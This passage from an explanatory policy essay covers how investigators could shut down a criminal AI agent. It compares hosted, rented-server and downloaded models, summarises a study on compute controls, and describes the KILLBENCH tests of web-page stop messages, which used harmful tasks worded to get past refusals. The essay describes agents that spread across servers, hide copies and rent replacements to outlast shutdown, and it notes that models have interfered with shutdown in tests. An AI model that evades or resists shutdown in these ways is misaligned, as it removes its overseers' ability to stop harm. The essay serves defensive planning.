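The hosted model is the easiest to stop. The hospital cannot tell from the criminal program's traffic whose model is behind it, so investigators may have to ask several developers to search their records. The right developer can then match its requests to the times of the attack and close the account within minutes. The criminal might open another account with a stolen card or move to another supplier. If the developer could not identify the account, it would have to let the attack continue or shut off the model for all its customers, who might include the hospital.

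In the second incident, the agent has its own copy of a model and runs on 20 servers in five countries. Each cloud company can turn off only its own servers, and a British order would reach only those in Britain. If investigators had a 95% chance of finding each server, and the chances were independent, they would have a 36% chance of finding all 20. To have a 90% chance of finding all 20, they would need a 99.5% chance of finding each one.

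In practice, the chances of finding each server would not be independent. One payment card might lead investigators to a dozen servers at once, and a careful agent might hide one server far better than the rest. The agent could also rent replacements. If it doubled its copies every day, investigators would have to shut down more than half of them each day to reduce the total. Freezing the money that pays for the servers might work faster than searching for each one.

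If the program on those 20 servers sends its requests to a hosted model, however, the developer could stop all the copies by closing one account, without knowing where any of the servers are. Investigators should therefore find out early where the model itself runs.

If a criminal runs a downloaded open-weight model on their own computer, neither the developer nor a cloud company can shut it down. The police have to identify the criminal and seize the machine. A very large model needs expensive chips, which narrows the search, but smaller models run on an ordinary computer. The British amendment would not apply, because a home computer is not a data centre.

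### Why location matters

Every switch outside the model acts on a specific target, such as an account, a cable or a chip, and the lock-holder has to know which one. A network address may not identify the right one, because it might belong to a hacked computer that only relays the attacker's messages, and that computer may lead to another in a different country. At each step, investigators need records from a new company, which may want a court order before releasing them.

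Barnett and colleagues, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, likewise argue that authorities must know where AI hardware is before they can inspect it or shut it down. They write in a 2025 study that governments might need the ability to restrict training, inference (running a finished model), and post-training (adapting a model after its main training). In an emergency, restricting inference matters most, because limits on training would not stop a dangerous model that already exists.

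The study then grades 35 measures by how close the technology is to being ready. Fifteen face no technical obstacle, 12 need significant work, and eight have no working prototype.

The ready measures include inspecting data centres, tracking shipments of new chips and installing controls that can shut down a data centre's chips. The eight missing measures include chips that securely report their own location, ways to monitor home computers, and software that reliably shows what a chip is being used for. Governments are therefore much better equipped to shut down a known system than to find a hidden one.

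The grades are preliminary estimates, and at least one may be out of date because prototype location checks now run on Nvidia's H100 chips. Location checks would still reveal little about chips whose owners do not take part.

The study also considers what would happen if world leaders acted only after AI had caused substantial harm. They would first have to deal with the emergency and then set up worldwide monitoring of AI chips. They might also have to restrict home computers if powerful models had already spread. A British power over large data centres would be a small part of such an effort.

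Open weights restrict what any of these measures can do, because no one controls every copy of a model once its developer publishes it. Barnett and colleagues rate limits on open release as technically ready, and most of the plans they examine depend on such limits. But limits would also take models away from defenders such as Hugging Face, which relied on an open-weight model in July.

### Stopping an agent without finding it

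A website's owner may not know where an agent is running but can still control what it reads on the site. *Can We Stop Malicious AI?* (Lee, Kim and Park, 2025) tests whether a message on a web page can make a harmful agent stop. Its benchmark is called KILLBENCH, and a revised version from 2026 covers newer models.

The researchers gave agents 550 harmful instructions, worded to get past the models' usual refusals. They covered eight categories of task, including harassment, collecting personal data and searching websites for security weaknesses. Each agent saw the message on the second page it opened. The researchers recorded whether it stopped immediately, stopped partway, carried on to the end, or had already refused before seeing the message.

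They used four models (Grok-4.3, GPT-5.2, Gemma4 and Qwen3.6) in three versions each: an ordinary text agent, one that also worked from images, and one with instructions to ignore any message telling it to stop. A further agent ran on a Qwen model without its safety training. The messages were also of four kinds:

- a direct command;
- a string of text that a computer had optimised to cause a refusal;
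- a legal warning;
- hidden text that a learning program had refined so that the model would judge the task to be wrong.

The main score leaves out runs in which the agent refused the task before seeing the message. Suppose an agent refuses 20 of 100 tasks this way, stops immediately after seeing the message in 40, stops partway through 10 and finishes the other 30. The score is the 40 immediate stops divided by the 80 runs in which the agent saw the message, or 50%.

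Whether an agent stopped depended heavily on the model and partly on chance. In tests on 250 harmless tasks, every message also stopped legitimate agents. A hospital that put such a message on its website might stop a thief's agent, but also a patient's agent trying to book an appointment.

Real attacks would probably be harder to stop. Lee and colleagues made sure that every agent that reached the second page read the message. A real agent might never open the right page, or its program might cut the message out, so they treat their scores as an upper limit. They also tested only agents that browse websites, and an agent that attacks a server directly may not read any pages. Even when the message works, the criminal can start again with a model that ignores it.

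A shutdown message sent from outside works only if the model complies, and some models have interfered with shutdown in tests. A dependable switch therefore has to act through a server, account or power supply that the model cannot control, which again requires finding the right one.

### A drill with hidden agents

The emergency exercises in Sobel's amendment would usefully test whether a data centre can receive an order and carry it out, but they would start with the right data centre already identified.

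A harder drill would give the lock-holder only the victim's records. An independent team could set up a dummy hospital network as the victim, along with a harmless agent that breaks into it and leaves files behind. The team would run some copies of the agent through a hosted model, some on rented servers in several countries, and some from downloaded weights on its own machines. Cloud companies and foreign governments would have to agree to the drill in advance, but they should not know its date.

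The team should record:

- how long the lock-holder took to find each copy, and how long to stop it;
- how many copies were still running after an hour, a day and a week;
- whether any came back after the lock-holder thought the job was done;
- what unrelated work the shutdown interrupted.

Everyone should agree beforehand on what counts as success, for example that all the copies stop within a day and none returns within a week. The share of copies stopped would be a misleading measure, because an agent that keeps one of its 20 servers can rent 19 more.

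One successful drill would prove little. Ten in a row would show, with 95% confidence, only that the switch works at least 74% of the time, and it would take 59 in a row to show that it works at least 95% of the time. Since a full international drill would be expensive, most of the drills would have to be smaller. The organisers should count each kind of incident separately, because successes against hosted models would not show whether the lock-holder could find a downloaded one.
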